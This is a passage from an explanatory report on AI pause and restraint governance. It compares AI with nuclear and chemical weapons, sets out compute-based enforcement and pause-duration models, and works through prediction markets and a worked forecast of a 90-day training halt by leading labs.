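| Substitutes | Weakly | A developer that stops training can still sell its existing models, until rivals' newer ones overtake them |
| Few producers | Partly | A handful of companies lead, but others are close behind |
| Little profit at stake | No | OpenAI has said that its halt hurt its competitive position |
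| Regulators blamed only for approvals | No | No US agency has to approve an advanced model before its developer trains or releases it |
| Checkable compliance | Partly | Inspectors could monitor large data centers, but not every copy of a model |

The rating for producers would have been higher a year or two ago. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone with suitable hardware run it. An agreement among three or four American companies would not bind Moonshot or its users.

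Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted federal law on August 3, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent. The nuclear regulators and ethics boards in AI Impacts' cases could block a project just by withholding permission. Nobody in the federal government has that job for AI, so a cautious government would have to take action to stop an AI project.

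### Why AI may be harder to restrain

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compared AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rated it less favorable for cooperation on most of them. Armies could fight without poison gas, and using it brought disgrace, whereas AI has no close substitute and leading the field brings prestige. The most important difference may be that civilian and military AI use the same models, chips and methods, so a country that gave up advanced AI for its army would also have to give up much of the technology's commercial value.

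Another problem is that governments may have less time to learn from what AI does than they had with earlier weapons. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and a comprehensive ban came in 1993. The treaty limiting the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after Hiroshima. Dasdan expects governments to have much less time with AI but calls this a conjecture.

The ratings are Dasdan's own judgments. The argument about rivalry depends on what each side wants most. If each of two countries would rather race even if the other holds back, both will race. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. But if each would rather hold back as long as the other does, the problem is mainly one of trust, and good inspections could solve it. Dasdan finds the prisoner's dilemma plausible for AI but does not prove that it applies, and acknowledges that other researchers consider the race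 a problem of trust. Dasdan also assumes that advanced AI would endanger everyone, including the winner, and leaders who don't believe that have less reason to hold back.

AI Impacts adds that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount in use. For example, two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, the degree of restraint achieved with nuclear power would not be enough to prevent one.

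### Why AI may be easier to restrain

Advanced AI currently depends on hardware that is hard to hide. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, notes that a handful of factories make nearly all of the best AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Barnett describes how governments could use this to enforce a limit:

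1. They prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing.
2. They move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers.
3. They track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored centers receive them.
4. They restrict research that would make the limit useless.
5. They let rival countries verify all of this.

People could keep using existing models, which would make the limit much easier to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, so the last step has a precedent.

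The scheme depends on dangerous models continuing to need large numbers of chips, and that could change quickly. Barnett's own figures include estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, in three years it would take about 3,700 at the slow rate and less than one at the fast rate. Smuggled chips and methods for training a model across many small sites would also weaken the limit. The scheme works best before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

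Incidents can also prompt caution. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and the July 2026 break-in led OpenAI to halt some of its training within weeks. But an incident doesn't always lead to the right precaution. After Chernobyl, much of the public concluded that nuclear power should end, not that engineers should design better reactors.

### How long a joint pause could last

If the United States and China did agree to pause, each would worry that the other was secretly carrying on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. A country that cheats later in the pause has more computing power, so it advances faster and leaves the other less time to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on, and at some point the monitoring costs more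 than one of the countries gains from the agreement.

In Gan's main example, the leading country starts six months ahead, and a rival that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up. If the rival cheated after two years of pausing, it would need less than six months. The agreement remains worthwhile to both sides for 18.9 months. If they also commit to equal, verified safety research, it lasts 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it lasts 31.8 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible.

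Those dates are only illustrative, because they depend on Gan's assumptions that computing power doubles every six months, that inspectors' findings are public and true, and that each outcome has a particular value to each government. They also change drastically with the assumed danger. With a 75% chance that unrestrained development ends in catastrophe, the agreement works only between about month 6 and month 10. With a 25% chance, it fails almost immediately. The more general result, that a pause gets harder to police as chips accumulate, seems sounder. It also suggests that an agreement should limit chips as well as training.

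Gan's pause would preserve the leader's advantage, which history suggests would make it hard to get rivals to agree. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to a study cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. A narrower gap in AI might therefore make China more willing to sign, but it might also give each side less time to catch the other cheating.

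### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have mostly considered a voluntary halt unlikely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 people put the chance of a safety pause in large training runs before 2026 at 2.5%, in a question opened in March 2024, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all*. A play-money market on the same question, Mantic's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, stood at 12%. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 10% chance that three or more leading laboratories would jointly promise to limit their AI's capabilities before 2026, and Metaculus later resolved a version of that question as "no". No major developer announced a pause by the deadline, so the low forecasts were reasonable.

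In early June 2026, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance that a major AI company would pause any research or training for safety reasons before 2027 at 10%, according to ClearMarket. OpenAI announced such a pause on August 18. If that settles the market as "yes", the traders' Brier score is a poor 0.81. But people had traded only about $5,000 in total, so the price reflected few opinions. It also predates the July break-in, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters expect now.

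These questions sound alike but cover different events. Kalshi's contract counts a halt of any length in work on any model, or in any other AI research, at any of four companies. The Metaculus question required a pause in *all* training runs above some size. The next table applies three wordings to OpenAI's two pauses, ignoring the questions' deadlines.

| Wording | August: two weeks, some training of the latest models | September: 11 days, all training of the most capable models |
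|---|---|---|
| Any research or training, for any length of time | Yes | Yes |
| All training runs above a certain size, for any length of time | Probably not | Probably |
| All training of the most capable models, for 90 days | No | No |

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies what action counts and how long it must last. Someone who predicted in 2025 that "AI companies will pause if things get dangerous" could claim success while a critic claimed failure, because the prediction doesn't define a pause or say how long one must last. Duration also matters for treaties, since an agreement that both sides would keep for six months might collapse in its second year.

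A forecast also has to specify who would impose a restriction. Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* describes a market that pays out if a moratorium on new AI data centers becomes law anywhere in the United States. A single state could satisfy it, and developers could build in a neighboring state instead. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* describes a market that requires a federal law, but either a limit on training or a ban on using AI in one kind of application would satisfy it.

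The trigger matters, since a developer might stop work only because it ran out of chips or lost a copyright lawsuit. Unlike Kehoe's pledge, a conditional forecast must also specify who decides whether the condition has been met.

### A worked forecast

A forecaster might estimate the chance that, before the end of 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will stop all training of its most capable models for at least 90 days in a row, citing safety. The halt would have to begin by October 3, 2027, which is about ten months away.

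The starting point is how often institutions acted within five years of credible evidence. For the commercial products (leaded gasoline, CFCs and social media) they did so in one case of three, which Laplace's rule turns into 40%. For the four kinds of laboratory research they did so every time, which gives 83%. If action is equally likely in every month, the chance *p* over five years becomes a chance over ten months of

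1 − (1 − *p*)^(10/60)

That is 8.2% for products and 25.8% for research. The next step is to convert these to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and multiply them by a factor for each feature. The factors are judgments, and a reader who disagrees with them can use others.

| Step | Commercial products | Laboratory research |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.089 | 0.348 |
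| Visible harm: the 2026 incidents have already led to pauses | × 2 | × 2 |
| Substitutes: existing models lose value quickly | × 0.75 | × 0.75 |
| Few producers: one company can halt without a deal | × 1 | × 1 |
| Profit: already reflected in the record for products | × 1 | × 0.5 |
| Regulators: none has to give permission | × 0.75 | × 0.75 |
| Checks: a company can't confirm that its rivals have stopped | × 0.75 | × 0.75 |
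| Chance of effective action | 7.0% | 12.8% |
| Chance that the action is a full halt of 90 days | × 0.25 | × 0.25 |
| **Result** | **1.7%** | **3.2%** |

The factor of 0.25 comes from Laplace's rule. Neither of OpenAI's two pauses was a full halt of 90 days, and the rule gives a probability of 1/4 after no successes in two cases.

The choice of reference class nearly doubles the estimate, and the size of this effect depends on the factor for profit. If profit made no difference, the estimate based on research would be 5.7%. If the profit factor were 0.25 instead of 0.5, both classes would give 1.7%. Setting the factors for substitutes, regulators and checks to 1 would raise the estimates to 3.8% and 6.5%.

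The calculation probably understates the chance of another pause and overstates the chance that it lasts 90 days. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and expects to do so again, so another pause of some kind is much more likely than 7% or 13%. The earlier pauses were short, so a one-in-four chance of lasting 90 days is probably too high. If another pause is 80% likely and has a one-in-20 chance of becoming a full 90-day halt, the probability of such a halt is 4%.
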